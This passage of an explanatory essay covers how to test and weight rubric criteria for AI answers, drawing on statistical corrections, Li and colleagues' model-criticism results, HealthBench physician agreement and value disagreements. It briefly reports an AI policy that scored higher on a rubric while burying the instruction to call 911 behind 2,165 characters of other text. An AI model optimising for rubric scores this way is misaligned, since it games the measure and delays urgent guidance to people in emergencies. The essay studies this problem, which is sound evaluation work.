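If 24 independent criticisms of a perfect model are each tested at the 5% level, with no adjustment for the number of tests, the chance that at least one appears statistically significant is about 71%. The simplest correction lowers the threshold for each criticism to 0.05/24, or about 0.2%.

In one test, Li and colleagues left an important variable, the floor where radon was measured, out of the radon model. The system generated 20 criticisms and kept five, four of which correctly pointed to the floor. Li and colleagues also tested null cases, in which the data came from the scientific model, and the rate of false criticisms closely followed the limit they had set.

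Like other significance tests, the method can pass differences too small to matter, so a developer would still have to set a minimal important difference. The method also needs many observations, so it could test a complaint that a chatbot often fails to mention urgent care, but not a complaint that a single answer sounds cold.

### Checking against outcomes

Li and colleagues also checked whether acting on the criticisms helped. A language model revised existing scientific models in response to the criticisms, and in 82% of cases the best revision predicted held-out data better than the original by more than two standard errors. This test is more convincing than asking people whether the criticisms sound sensible, though choosing the best of several revisions inflates the result somewhat.

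For advice to people, the equivalent test is whether meeting a criterion changes what they do or what happens to them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one policy wrote 2,165 characters of other text before telling a user to call 911. To measure how much this matters, a developer could randomly give volunteers one of two answers to an imagined emergency and ask what they would do first. Both answers would contain the same sentences, but one would open with the instruction to call and the other would put it after the rest of the text.

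If 95% would call after reading the first version and 90% after the second, the developer would need about 430 readers of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Raising the share of people who call in an emergency by five percentage points would justify giving the criterion a heavy weight. The same experiment with a thermometer brand would probably find no effect on anything important, even if the brand split the answers evenly.

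Random assignment matters because, in ordinary records, answers that open with the key instruction may also be more accurate. Opening that way could then predict good outcomes without causing them.

The choice of outcome can also reintroduce the original problem. User ratings are easy to collect, but a parent may give a high rating to a confident, friendly answer that recommends waiting until morning. Asking volunteers what they would do comes closer to measuring what matters, though their answers may differ from what they would do at three in the morning. Even a large experiment may include no cases of a very rare harm, so developers have to rely on medical knowledge instead.

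### Who decides what is important

All these methods eventually rely on someone's judgement of importance, and experts disagree. In HealthBench, physicians checked whether answers met 34 criteria that other physicians had already agreed on. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the average physician scored 0.65 for agreement with the others' labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure ranged from 0.74 for criteria about health data to 0.57 for those about complex responses. These physicians only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion, and they might agree even less about how much each criterion should count.

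More evidence can settle some disagreements. If two doctors differ on whether a symptom is dangerous in a ten-week-old baby, they need medical research, not a vote among parents. Other disagreements are about conventions, such as whether accountants should show costs as negative numbers. Because accountants differ on this, Poeltl and colleagues chose one set of conventions and gave it to every AI agent before the work began, so that an agent would lose points for ignoring an instruction rather than for failing to guess the evaluator's taste.

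The hardest disagreements are about what people value. Suppose two answers to the parent are equally safe, but one adds a list of warning signs and the other is half as long. A paediatrician gives the warning signs a weight of 6 and brevity a weight of 2, while a group of parents gives them 2 and 6. Averaging gives both criteria a weight of 4, so the answers tie even though the paediatrician and the parents each prefer one. The developer would learn more by scoring the answers under each set of weights. If the same answer wins under both, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If the winner changes, the developer can report both results or let users choose how much detail they want.

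With strict priority, deciding which criteria are essential matters more than setting any weight, because each essential criterion can veto an otherwise excellent answer. Requiring experts to agree on the list keeps out personal preferences, but it can also leave out a danger that only one specialist knows about. So a specialist who wants to add a criterion should have to name the harm it prevents and show the evidence, and the others should judge that evidence instead of outvoting the specialist.
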